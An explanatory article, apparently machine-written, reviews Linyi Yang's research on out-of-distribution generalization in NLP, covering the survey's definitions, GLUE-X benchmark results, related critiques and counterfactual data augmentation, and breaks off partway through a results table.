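# Linyi Yang's research on out-of-distribution generalization in natural language processing

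## What "out-of-distribution" means and how the survey classifies failures

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds software to analyse and produce human language. For most NLP systems, a developer trains a model on thousands of texts labelled with the correct answers, then measures how often the model is right on texts it has not seen. Models that score well on unseen texts from the same source as their training examples often do worse on texts from another source. Researchers call the ability to stay accurate across such a change out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization.

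Linyi Yang is an assistant professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in China, according to SUSTech's *Faculty* page. The *Linyi Yang* page of the ACL Anthology, an archive of NLP research, lists Yang's papers on this problem, which date from 2021. That year, Yang, Jiazheng Li and four co-authors automatically generated counterfactual examples, which are training texts with a small edit that changes the correct label. In 2022, Yang, Shuibai Zhang, Yue Zhang and six others introduced GLUE-X, a benchmark for measuring the loss of accuracy on out-of-distribution data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (2023), by Yang, Song and eight colleagues, is the survey that brings the work together. Yue Zhang is its corresponding author. Yang has since moved towards AI systems that do research and the reasoning of large language models, the interests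 listed on Yang's personal homepage, *Actively Employing 26 Fall Masters, and PhDs*.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution data

A developer building a sentiment classifier, which labels reviews positive or negative, might collect film reviews, set aside a random tenth and train the model on the rest. The reviews set aside are in-distribution (ID) test data because they come from the same source as the training data. If a shop then runs the classifier on reviews of kettles and headphones, those reviews are out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Buyers write about leaks and battery life, while film critics write about plots and acting. Some words also differ in sentiment between the two sources. For example, "predictable" is usually a complaint about a thriller but praise for a thermostat. The difference between the two sources is called a distribution shift.

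For decades NLP researchers relied mostly on random splits like the film-review one, as Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. Scores on such tests climbed fast. On GLUE, a popular suite of language-understanding tasks, they rose from between 60 and 70 at its 2018 release to above 90 less than a year later. Many studies then found failures in models with top scores on random splits, and Yang's survey tries to define and sort those failures.

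### The survey's definition

Let P_train be the distribution behind the training data and P_test the distribution behind the test data, each covering texts x together with their labels y. Yang and colleagues call the situation out-of-distribution when

P_train ≠ P_test

A joint distribution factors as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x), so the inequality can hold because either factor changes. P(x) changes when the texts change, for example from film reviews to kettle reviews. P(y|x) changes when the correct label for the same text changes, for example if a company decides that lukewarm reviews now count as negative. The definition sets no minimum size for either change, so film reviews from two neighbouring months would strictly satisfy it. The survey sets a stricter condition for a single document, which must come from a distribution "significantly different" from the target one, but it gives no measure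 of difference or cut-off.

Another sentence in the survey applies the same term to models. A classifier "is considered OOD" if the shift makes it perform significantly worse on the new distribution. Suppose two classifiers both reach 92% on film reviews, but on the same set of product reviews one falls to 78% while the other stays at 91%. Only the weaker model would "be OOD", even though both were tested on the same data. If this criterion were used to decide whether data are out-of-distribution, success on OOD data could never be recorded, because a robust model would never count as having faced any. The criterion also requires separating the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the new data (product reviews might be harder for people too), and the survey offers no procedure for that.

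More charitably, the sentence may simply describe a brittle model, since Yang and colleagues remark that OOD can be perceived at the level of both the data and the model. That idea is useful, but calling it OOD is confusing. Defining OOD as a difference between distributions is safer, because it leaves the drop in accuracy to be measured.

### The detection rule

A developer who cannot prevent OOD inputs may at least want to spot them. The survey gives this rule:

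g(x) = [ max_y P(y|x) < ε ]

Here P(y|x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to label y for text x, and ε is a threshold. The square brackets return 1 (out-of-distribution) when the highest label probability is below ε, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose ε is 0.7 and the film classifier is given a product review: "This kettle is a perfect example of wasted money." Because "perfect" nearly always accompanied praise in film reviews, the model might answer positive with probability 0.97. That is well above 0.7, so the rule classifies the review as in-distribution, and the positive prediction is wrong. For a film review that reads "It has its moments," the model might split 0.55 to 0.45, and the rule would classify an in-distribution text as out-of-distribution.

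Both errors have the same cause: the rule measures how sure the model is of its label. Yang and colleagues describe it as a threshold on the probability that the document is OOD, and just before it they derive such a probability by averaging over possible settings θ of the model's parameters:

P(OOD|x) = Σ_θ P(OOD|θ, x) · P(θ|x)

But P(OOD|x) does not appear in g. A rule based on it would flag a document when this probability exceeded some threshold. Another problem is that the derivation uses "OOD" in both of the survey's senses. The survey describes P(OOD|θ) as the prior probability that the *model* is OOD, and P(x|OOD, θ) as the likelihood of x given that the *document* is OOD.

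Low confidence can still be a useful warning sign that text is unfamiliar, but models may stay confident when the text contains shortcuts. The survey's appendix describes a 2021 method by Du and colleagues for preventing overconfident predictions on examples with strong shortcuts. An alternative to using confidence is density estimation, which estimates how probable the text is under the training distribution and ignores the label. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, cite evidence that it works well when style or other background properties of the text have changed.

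### Data variance and shortcut features

The survey sorts OOD problems by whether the explanation starts from the data or from the model.

*Data variance* is a change of domain. For example, a model may be trained on technology articles, with words like "blockchain" and "network", and then tested on biology articles about vaccines and diagnostics. The labels may stay the same, as "positive" and "negative" do for reviews of films and kettles, or they may differ. A program that tags names has to find people and locations in news articles, but chemicals and symptoms in biomedical text.

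Yang and colleagues treat this class as domain generalization, which assumes that no data from the target domain, labelled or unlabelled, are available during training. But their appendix describes the methods for shared labels as relying on a few examples or on unlabelled data from the target domain. They acknowledge in the limitations section that the survey does not distinguish domain generalization from domain adaptation, which allows such data. The distinction matters when comparing results because a model trained on unlabelled kettle reviews has already been exposed to the vocabulary of the reviews it will be tested on.

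*Shortcut features* are cues that predict the label in the training data but don't make it correct. In "I like this movie", the word "like" is the rationale because it justifies a positive label, while "movie" would be a shortcut. A reading-comprehension model can answer a question about a date by picking the only date in the passage, without understanding the question or the passage.

The survey's main example comes from natural language inference (NLI), in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) studied SNLI, a dataset for which crowd workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every premise. The researchers trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared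 with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The classifier could do this because the workers tended to write each kind of hypothesis in recognizable ways, such as using "nobody" and "no" in contradictions and adding purposes like "to catch a stick" to neutral hypotheses.

Hypothesis length was also a clue to the label. Of the entailed hypotheses, 60% had seven tokens (roughly, words) or fewer. Half of the hypotheses with at least twelve tokens were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. The EMNLP survey repeats these figures but mistakenly links very short hypotheses to *contradiction* rather than entailment. Its diagram contains the same error. The contradiction example in SNLI's guidelines for workers was "The pets are sitting on a couch", but the diagram has the three-word "Pets are sitting" as its example of a short hypothesis.

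The EMNLP version introduced the mistake. Nine of the ten authors had posted an earlier version in May 2023, Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification*, which correctly describes the short hypotheses as entailments. The May version has the same two classes under the names "Systematic Data Variance" and "Distorted Features". It assumes that an OOD document contains vocabulary or language outside the target distribution, while the EMNLP version says only that it *may*. The looser wording is better because a test set can make the length cue unreliable even if it contains only familiar words.

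The largest change concerns compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of known parts, such as a command that joins two familiar instructions in an unfamiliar way. The May text put it under features, as a mismatch between the abstract structure of a task and the language that expresses it. The EMNLP text puts it under data, but the appendix tables still list it under shortcut features. The same tables list annotation artifacts, the phenomenon that Gururangan and colleagues documented, under data variance.

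### Whether the two classes can be separated

The survey also classifies some individual papers in two different ways. The EMNLP text uses a 2021 study by Lai and colleagues, on why reading-comprehension models learn shortcuts, as an example of shortcut features, but a table lists it under data variance. The story-ending study by Cai, Tu and Gimpel (2017) is listed under annotation artifacts in one table and compositional generalization in another.

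Some of this is careless filing, but there is also a reason in the mathematics. Suppose the correct label of every text stays fixed, so that P(y|x) does not change, and only the mix of texts changes. Let b be a surface cue such as length. The relation between the cue and the label is an average over all texts that share the cue:

P(y|b) = Σ P(y|x) · P(x|b), summed over texts x with cue b

When the mix P(x|b) changes, P(y|b) can change with it, even though no text has a new label. A model that relied on b then fails. The change in the data and the failure of the shortcut are two descriptions of the same event. For example, moving between film and thermostat reviews changes the domain, and "predictable" stops working as a cue. Li and colleagues reach a similar view, noting that neural networks easily learn the background features of a genre, such as its style, as if they were relevant to the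 label.

The distinction is still useful for designing experiments. A researcher can stay with film reviews and edit them so that a suspected shortcut leads to the wrong answer, or change the domain and measure how much accuracy drops. The two tests can give different results. Li and colleagues report that filtering biased examples out of the training data may help against dataset bias but lower accuracy under natural domain shift, because the discarded examples also carried useful knowledge. The classes therefore seem worth keeping as two kinds of test, but they work poorly as categories for sorting papers, and the survey's description of them as two "perspectives" is more accurate than its tables. The May version even traces the problems to a shared cause, because the same methods recur as remedies for different ones.

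### Whether shortcuts are unavoidable

The survey's most general claim also became stronger between the two versions. In May, Yang and colleagues wrote that shortcut learning *results from* inductive reasoning, meaning reasoning from examples to a general rule. In the EMNLP version, they wrote that shortcut learning "cannot be avoided". They argue briefly in the appendix that inductive learning relies on patterns in the training data, which can produce models that do well on familiar data and poorly on new data. They conclude that the OOD challenge is unavoidable with deep learning, though various techniques can alleviate it.

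The argument as written moves from "can" to "must", but a better version can be built from an example in the May text. In "Jonny's movies are great", the word "great" decides the label and "Jonny" is spurious. If every positive review in a small training set contains both words and no negative review contains either, a learner can label the whole set correctly by checking for either word. Training error then provides no basis for choosing the right word, and a learner that relies on "Jonny" will mislabel "Cathy's movies are great". This much holds for any learner that has only those examples.

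The learner does not necessarily end up with the shortcut. If the data also included one negative review, "Jonny's new film is dull", the Jonny rule would start making errors. Whether a shortcut can be learned depends on the data, and Gururangan and colleagues include this condition in their conclusion that supervised models will exploit shortcuts "if such exist".

Evidence from other NLI datasets bears this out for length:

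- In clinical text, *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) found that hypothesis length did not help to tell the labels apart.
- *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) built NLI examples by converting questions and answers, and found little or no correlation between length and label. The tell-tale negation words had gone from the non-entailed examples too.
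- In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, the pattern runs the other way, with longer entailments and shorter neutral hypotheses. A model that had learned SNLI's habit would be misled.

The length cue therefore depends on the dataset and how people made it. Removing every cue is harder. The clinical dataset had other shortcuts: when a hypothesis offered a plausible cause for something in the premise, the pair was neutral 57.8% of the time. The SEA-NLI team tested a rule that ranks hypotheses by length and calls the longest one an entailment. It scored 51.02% before they filtered the data and 39.02% on the normal set afterwards, not far above the third expected from random guessing. On the hard set it scored 54.04%, which they attributed to a surplus of entailments there. Gururangan and colleagues had already warned that filtering can create new artifacts. If every contradiction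 containing "no" is deleted, for example, the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed examples. They suggested balancing cues across labels instead of removing them.

The defensible claim is therefore narrower than the EMNLP wording. Training examples alone cannot guarantee that a model has learned the right rule, and large datasets will probably always contain some accidental cue. But better data or information from outside the training set can remove or outweigh any given shortcut. Yang and colleagues seem to accept this, since most of their survey reviews remedies. They also leave the cause open, blaming induction in one passage and deep learning in another. Their closing proposal to avoid spurious correlations by combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning is promising if neural networks are the cause, but much less so if the cause is learning from examples in general.

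### Other classifications

Two surveys from the same period divide the field differently. Hupkes and colleagues do not look for a single dividing line. They describe each experiment along five axes:

- the motivation: practical, cognitive, intrinsic (has the model learned the task as intended?) or fairness
- the type of generalization: compositional, structural, or across tasks, languages or domains, with robustness as a sixth type
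- the kind of shift: covariate (a change in the inputs), label, full or assumed
- the source of the shift: naturally occurring, a deliberate partition of natural data, or partly or fully generated data
- the locus, meaning the stages of training and testing between which the shift falls

The film-to-kettle test would be classed as practical in motivation, cross-domain in type and natural in source. For a pre-trained model, the shift would occur between fine-tuning and testing. The 2022 version of the survey covered 449 papers and 619 experiments. *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2023), the published article, classifies more than 700 experiments.

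Li and colleagues treat the problems studied by three separate research communities as covariate shift: domain generalization, dataset biases, and adversarial robustness, which studies small edits made to fool a model. They compare the three by which features of the text change. *Semantic* features are relevant to the true label. *Background* features, such as syntax or style, are irrelevant to it, as are *biased* features, though these appear relevant in the training data.

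| Test | Yang and colleagues | Hupkes and colleagues, by type | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews to product reviews | Data variance | Domain | Domain generalization |
| NLI pairs in which length no longer gives away the label | Shortcut features in the text, data variance in the tables | Robustness | Dataset biases |
| New combinations of familiar parts | Data variance in the text, shortcut features in the tables | Compositional | No class of its own |

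With the five-axis scheme, researchers don't have to classify compositional generalization as a matter of either data or features. But the scheme describes experiments and does not explain failures. Knowing that a test is cross-domain and natural is not enough to identify which cue a model relied on. The feature scheme of Li and colleagues comes closer to an explanation, and it defines biased features, which Yang's survey does not. But it assumes that correct labels stay fixed while texts change, and Li and colleagues point out that test builders sometimes violate this assumption. An automatic edit meant to fool a model may change the answer a human reader would give, so a model's response may be marked wrong when it is correct.

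## How much accuracy models lost on GLUE-X

Yang's argument that familiar test data overstate what language models can do rests largely on measurements in *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned 19 pre-trained language models, training each one further on a single task, and then tested them on data from other sources. On average, the models lost 20.05% of their in-distribution score.

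### How the benchmark works

GLUE-X keeps the training data of eight GLUE tasks and adds new test sets with the same labels. The setting is domain generalization, so the models get no data from the new sources before the test.

For sentiment analysis, a model learns from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The researchers keep the version of the model that scores best on other SST-2 sentences. They run it unchanged on 50,000 IMDB film reviews, 598,000 Yelp reviews, 4 million Amazon reviews and 205,041 reviews from the shopping site Flipkart. ELECTRA-large, the strongest of the 19 models, scored 97.25 on SST-2 and 94.67 on the new reviews. The relative drop is the share of the original score that the model lost:

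(97.25 − 94.67) / 97.25 = 2.7%

Over all eight tasks, its average score fell much further:

(89.18 − 74.62) / 89.18 = 16.33%

The 20.05% figure is the mean of 19 such percentages, which run from 16.33% for ELECTRA-large to 22.88% for the smallest version of GPT-2.

| Training data and task | New test data | ELECTRA-large, ID | ELECTRA-large, OOD | Humans, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | IMDB, Yelp, Amazon, Flipkart | 97.25 | 94.67 | 92.36 |
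| MNLI, inference | MNLI mismatched, SNLI, SICK | 89.29 | 76.94 | 84.13 |
| QNLI, question answering as inference | NewsQA | 93.65 | 80.44 | 81.10 |
| RTE, entailment | SciTail, HANS | 88.45 | 78.74 | 86.53* |
| MRPC, paraphrase | QQP, Twitter | 92.60 | 69.96 | 79.31* |
| QQP, duplicate questions | MRPC, Twitter | 89.84 | 77.24 | 78.46* |
| STS-B, similarity | SICK | 88.06 | 81.14 | 80.28 |
| CoLA, grammatical acceptability | Grammar Test | 74.33 | 37.85 | 58.98 |
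| Average | | 89.18 | 74.62 | 80.14 |

*Provisional human score

CoLA has a large effect on the headline figure. Without it, the mean drop across the 19 models would be about 15.4%. CoLA is also scored by Matthews correlation, on which guessing scores about zero, rather than by accuracy, so its percentage drop is hard to compare with those of the other tasks.

The new CoLA test may also apply a different standard. Yang and colleagues built it from multiple-choice questions in school English exams, labeling sentences acceptable if they contained the right answer and unacceptable if they contained a wrong one. One unacceptable example is "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't." Here "yes" clashes with "isn't", but someone judging only sentence structure might accept it. In the survey's terms, P(y|x) may have changed as well as P(x).

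Yang and colleagues also attribute the large drop on CoLA to its test set differing most from its training data, since they say drops grow with the size of the shift. Their own measurements don't support this. They measured shift with maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between a language model's numerical representations of two sets of texts. It was 0.23 between CoLA and its new test set but 2.4 between the sentiment datasets SST-2 and IMDB, where performance fell far less.

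### The human baseline

Human scores help separate the effect of distribution shift from the difficulty of the new data. A crowdsourcing company recruited people with English degrees or doctorates from English-speaking countries. They read instructions and a few in-distribution examples, then labelled 1,000 items from each new dataset. Two people labelled each item, except in SICK, where ten did.

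Human scores fell by 6.96 points, from 87.10 to 80.14, while ELECTRA-large's fell by 14.56. The annotators had not trained on thousands of SST-2 sentences, so their scores probably fell because the new items were harder or had less reliable labels. If so, nearly half of ELECTRA-large's loss might have the same cause. This is a rough estimate, because Yang and colleagues describe the human labelling of the new data but not where the 87.10 came from.

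People beat the best model on five of the eight tasks: MNLI, RTE, MRPC, QQP and CoLA. A footnote in the final version, published at the ACL conference in July 2023, still marks the human scores for RTE, MRPC and QQP as provisional. CoLA alone accounts for nearly half of the 5.52-point average gap between people and ELECTRA-large.

Several other numbers need care:

- Some descriptions of GLUE-X give 13 test datasets, while the final abstract gives 15. The paper's list has 14 different datasets in 16 pairings with training data, and *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) counts 16.
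- The introduction to the preprint, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *GLUE-X*, puts the human average at 81.3. The final introduction has 80.1, in line with the main table's 80.14. An appendix table still has different scores for the three provisional tasks, and its human row averages 81.3 even though the printed average is 80.14.
- The final text puts the human lead over ELECTRA-large at 6.69%. That is the gap in points from the older human average.
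- The printed human drop is 7.82%, but a fall from 87.10 to 80.14 is 7.99%.
- The paper compares this relative drop with drops of 11.51 and 11.49 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are in points. As relative drops they would be about 15%, slightly smaller than ELECTRA-large's.

With either set of provisional scores, people still lead on average and beat the best model on the same five tasks.

### Architecture, size and in-distribution accuracy

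Yang and colleagues suggest that architecture matters more than size in determining how much accuracy a model loses. The three T5 models support this, with drops of 16.98%, 18.47% and 18.57% even though the largest has 12 times as many parameters as the smallest. But drops among the ELECTRA models range from 16.33% to 21.11%, a slightly wider spread than the 16.33% to 20.97% among five different architectures with 334 to 360 million parameters. Architecture and size both seem to matter, but the results for these 19 models don't show which matters more. Models with different architectures also differ in their pre-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture.

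Training method made little difference in the one case GLUE-X reports, RoBERTa-base on MNLI. Linear probing, which trains only the model's output layer, did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning did slightly better.

On most tasks, models with higher in-distribution scores also had higher out-of-distribution scores. Yang and colleagues report MRPC as an exception, describing the two scores as inversely correlated, but across the 19 models in their tables the correlation is about +0.6. Some pairs of models do rank differently on the two scores. ELECTRA-base, for example, beat T5-small by two points on MRPC itself but trailed it by 12 on the new data. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small number of test samples may explain the exception, but this fits poorly with new test sets that together contain more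 than 420,000 sentence pairs.

### What rationale overlap can show

A model can get the right answer from the wrong words. To look for this, Yang and colleagues asked people to mark the rationales in 6,000 reviews from each of IMDB, Yelp and Amazon. They estimated which words mattered to a model by deleting short phrases:

φ(p, D) = E[ l(D) − l(D without p) ]

Here l is the model's raw score for the correct label, p is a phrase of up to three words, and E is an average over sampled texts D that contain the phrase. In "This movie was so unbelievably bad", deleting "movie" should change a robust model's score very little, while deleting "bad" should change it a lot.

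The researchers then compared the model's words with the human rationales using precision (the share of the model's words that people had also marked), recall (the share of the human-marked words that the model used), and F1, which combines the two. Yang and colleagues treat the result as an indication of trust.

RoBERTa-large had the third-highest out-of-distribution average and scored 93.07 on the new sentiment data, but its rationale overlap was the lowest, with an F1 of 11.45. ELECTRA-small had the highest F1, at 20.54, with a precision of only 15%. Disagreement between annotators can't explain such low figures, since their agreement was between 0.84 and 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

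The deletion method might explain some of it. If a review contains "dull", "lazy" and "waste", a model that uses all three words may remain confident when any one of them is deleted, so each would seem unimportant. Averaging over several texts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. High overlap can also mislead, because a model may pick out "good" in "not good" and still get the label wrong.

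The ranking also depends on the task. On e-SNLI, a set of inference examples with human explanations, RoBERTa-large came second of 19 models with an F1 of 34.89, and all the models scored between 30.93 and 34.98. Because rationale overlap can rank the same model last on one task and second on another, it is weak evidence of a model's general trustworthiness. It seems most useful for choosing which models to inspect. Showing that a model relies on a shortcut still requires testing it on texts in which the suspected cue has changed.

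### Whether the shifts were hard enough

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) criticized GLUE-X for choosing datasets mainly by popularity. They argued that many supposedly OOD test sets were too similar to the training data or too easy. For example, SST and IMDB both contain film reviews, and they scored 84.62 on a measure of similarity in meaning where identical datasets score 100.

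However, IMDB is the furthest of the four new sentiment sets from SST-2 by the distance measure GLUE-X uses. That distance may reflect length or style, since SST texts average about 19 words and IMDB reviews more than 200. The criticism is stronger for MNLI, because one of its three new test sets is the "mismatched" part of MNLI itself, which is only 0.037 from the training data by the same measure.

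Yuan and colleagues built an alternative called BOSS, with five tasks and 20 datasets. Each task has one large, varied training set and three test sets from different sources. To choose the test sets, they discarded candidates close in meaning to the training data and then favoured those that caused the largest drops. For sentiment, they trained T5-large on Amazon reviews and obtained these scores:

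| Test data | Score | In BOSS? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (in-distribution) | 90.94 | Yes, as training source |
| IMDB | 92.69 | No |
| Yelp | 89.25 | No |
| SST | 75.16 | Yes |
| SemEval (tweets) | 49.90 | Yes |
| DynaSent (includes sentences written to fool models) | 47.38 | Yes |

The IMDB score is somewhat inflated because IMDB has only positive and negative labels, while Amazon and the three chosen test sets also have neutral. Even without it, the Yelp result shows that a model can lose almost no accuracy when the source of the data changes.

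BOSS measures something different from GLUE-X. It uses datasets selected for large drops in accuracy, which makes the benchmark demanding, but its average cannot show how much accuracy models typically lose when the source of the data changes. Several of its test sets are also adversarial, so they are deliberately difficult as well as from a different source, and the main results include no human scores to separate the two effects. The final GLUE-X paper appeared a month after the BOSS preprint and contains no response to it.

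Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) tested the same concern more broadly in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*. They collected 101 pairings of training and test data from recent papers and fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters. In 14 pairings with OOD test sets, at least one model scored above 90% in-distribution and lost no more than three points on the new data, so they concluded that these pairings were no longer much use for studying robustness. ELECTRA-large's combined sentiment result on GLUE-X would meet the same standard. But models in the 2023 study still failed on many other pairings, including almost all of those for paraphrase, a task that also had large drops on GLUE-X.

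In BOSS, Yuan and colleagues also examined in more detail how in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy move together, by varying model size, training time, the amount of training data and the number of trainable parameters. For sentiment and name recognition, the two scores rose together in a straight line, though the out-of-distribution score rose more slowly. In question answering, the out-of-distribution score rose slowly at first and then quickly. In inference, it mostly fell before it rose, perhaps because models learned cues such as word overlap before they learned the task. On one adversarial test of toxic-comment detection, better in-distribution scores went with worse scores on the altered comments throughout. So the kind of reversal that Yang and colleagues reported for MRPC is possible, though their own MRPC scores don't show one.

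### Whether out-of-distribution tests reveal shortcuts

A shortcut may still work even when the data changes a lot. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, using models trained on the question-answering dataset SQuAD to answer questions by selecting words from a passage. They ranked the models by accuracy on five other datasets and, separately, by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. To measure reliance, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those that a shortcut could solve and those that it couldn't, then calculated the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second.

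They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and about 0 when they are unrelated. The last column gives the average reliance on shortcuts, measured as a percentage drop, when they trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset instead.

| Dataset | τ with shortcut ranking | Shortcut reliance after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 15.28 |
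| AdversarialQA | 0.78 | 2.79 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.17 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22 |

Scores on SearchQA and NaturalQuestions were much worse indicators of shortcut reliance than scores on an ordinary in-distribution test. Choosing the top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could select one that relied 23% more on shortcuts. One reason is that datasets from different sources can contain the same shortcuts, so a model can rely on them and still score well on a new dataset. This can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA scores were the best indicator even though training on TriviaQA produced heavy reliance on shortcuts.

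The study did not test GLUE-X's tasks, and it covered only known shortcuts. It still weakens the case that a model understands a task if its accuracy drops only slightly. GLUE-X, for example, uses SNLI to test models trained on MNLI. If MNLI has some of the annotation artifacts that Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI, a model could use them to score well on both datasets. HANS, one of the two test sets for RTE, is a better safeguard because it was designed to expose shortcuts.

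### Results on newer models

On BOSS, the large language models of 2023 narrowed some of the widest gaps. Without task-specific training, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 74.46 on DynaSent and 68.33 on SemEval, far above the fine-tuned T5-large, but it scored lower on Amazon reviews, 85.63 against 90.94. Yuan and colleagues found that, across tasks, fine-tuned models generally did better on in-distribution data, while large language models did better on most of the other datasets. They warned that the large models' pre-training data might have included the test data.

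In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) avoided part of that problem by controlling the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on real chatbot requests, then tested them on requests from later months, other user groups or other places. In each of 192 settings, GPT-4o compared the model's answers with those of a second model fine-tuned on data that included the target period, group or place. The model trained without that data lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the user group changed.

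These percentages measure how often a model's answer was judged worse, not how much its accuracy dropped. A slightly worse answer counts the same as a useless one, and two equally good models would each be judged worse up to half the time. Seegmiller and Preum also cite GLUE-X as evidence that large language models often lose 20%, but that figure comes from 19 fine-tuned models with at most 774 million parameters. Their own experiment shows that fine-tuning a newer model on one population's requests can leave it at a disadvantage with another's, but the experiment did not include the much larger general-purpose systems that most people now use.

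## Methods for making models generalize

Attempts to reduce these losses change the training data, the way a model represents text, or the training procedure. In their survey, Yang and colleagues sort the methods into three groups along these lines:

- *Data augmentation* adds edited copies of training texts. It mostly targets shortcut features, because a well-chosen edit can break the link between a cue and a label.
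- *Model-level operations* look for features that mean the same thing in every domain, so they mostly target data variance. In adversarial training, for example, a classifier learns to guess a text's domain from the model's internal representation, and training adjusts that representation until the guesses fail.
- *Training approaches* change what training minimizes or which parameters it updates. They can target either problem, depending on how a developer divides the training data.

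The groups overlap. For example, the survey lists invariant risk minimization as a training approach, but it is also a way to find features that work across domains.

### Counterfactual and semi-factual edits

A counterfactual edit changes the correct label, while a semi-factual edit keeps it. The first two texts below come from Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), *Exploring the Efficacy of Automatically Generated Counterfactuals for Sentiment Analysis*. The third applies a semi-factual edit to the same sentence.

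| Version | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nolan's films always shock people, thanks to his superb directing skills | Positive |
| Counterfactual | Nolan's movies always bore people, thanks to his poor directorial skills | Negative |
| Semi-factual | Bigelow's films always shock people, thanks to her superb directing skills | Positive |

If no other training text mentions Nolan, a model could learn from the original alone that the name signals praise. With the counterfactual added, "Nolan" appears once under each label and no longer predicts either one, while "superb" still appears only in a positive text. The semi-factual has a weaker effect because it adds praise without Nolan, but "Nolan" still appears only in a positive text. Semi-factuals are easier to produce, however, because a program only has to leave the rationale unchanged, whereas a counterfactual needs new words that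 reverse the meaning.

### Generating counterfactuals automatically

Kaushik and colleagues had earlier paid crowd workers to write counterfactuals for 2,440 IMDB film reviews, 1,707 of them in the training set. The 2021 method replaces the workers with a program:

1. In each sentence, the program finds words whose sentiment in a dictionary matches the label. It ranks them with a version of the deletion measure that GLUE-X later used, dividing the change in the classifier's score by the original score.
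2. It makes one version by deleting the most important word. It makes another by replacing the important words with words of opposite sentiment, chosen from 100 suggestions by a masked language model (a model that fills gaps in text). "Badly directed, badly acted and boring" becomes "well directed, well acted and entertaining".
3. If the classifier's prediction has not flipped, the program swaps further words. One edited review called a film "pretty good" and a performance "lifelike", but the classifier still labelled it negative. The program then identified "her" as a possible cause and replaced it with "their".
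4. It keeps only edits that score above 0.55 on a measure of similarity to the original, which was the lowest score among the human-written counterfactuals.

Training on the result changed which words BERT relied on. In the Nolan sentence, the weight of "film" fell from 0.446 to 0.019 and that of "superb" rose from 0.213 to 0.627. BERT's accuracy on data from other sources also rose:

| Test data | Original reviews | With human counterfactuals | With automatic counterfactuals |
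|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80.0 | 83.3 | 84.7 |
| Twitter | 72.6 | 82.8 | 83.8 |
| Yelp | 84.3 | 86.6 | 87.9 |

The average gain was 6.5 points with automatic counterfactuals and 5.3 with human ones. Some of this may come from having more data. The augmented sets had about 3,400 reviews, but the paper prints the same baseline scores twice, once for 3,400 original reviews and once for 1,700. A comparison with 1,700 extra ordinary reviews would settle the question. The quality of the edits clearly mattered, since adding 1,700 edits from below the similarity cut-off lowered accuracy on Yelp to 79.0.

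Larger models gained less on the original film reviews. Automatic counterfactuals added 3.2 points for BERT-base and 0.6 for a large version of BERT, while XLNet-large lost 0.4. Yang and colleagues suggest that larger pre-trained models may already be less sensitive to spurious patterns.

The program also depends on explicit sentiment words, so it had trouble with "Watch this only if someone has a gun to your head … maybe", which is negative but has no obvious word to reverse. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that minimal edits sometimes fail to change the sentiment and can make text less grammatical, and proposes looser rewrites that keep only the topic. Large language models have since made the editing easy. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), one prompt turns a review calling a film "dull, predictable" into one calling it "engaging, enjoyable,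 and pleasantly surprising". That edit is meant to explain a prediction, though, and a fluent edit is not necessarily useful training data.

### Marking rationales and correcting the model

*A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents a two-stage method in which people mark the reasons for a review's label instead of rewriting the review.

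Annotators first mark the rationales in 50 film reviews, in phrases of up to three words. They skip star ratings, since other datasets may use different scales. A program then makes seven semi-factuals from each review by replacing 5% of the words outside the rationales with a masked language model's suggestions. This gives 350 extra examples.

After training, the researchers delete words to find the phrases the model relies on, and people check those phrases. If the model treats the title "Soylent Green" as a reason for a positive label, the program adds copies with invented titles such as "Gang Orange". If the model overlooks a real reason, such as "fine" in a sentence about a fine actor, the program adds that sentence as a separate training example. The researchers then retrain the model. This stage uses 100 reviews and 700 generated examples.

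Lu and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base on four other datasets and included the earlier counterfactual methods:

| Training data | Twitter | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reviews | 77.3 | 79.3 | 91.5 | 89.6 |
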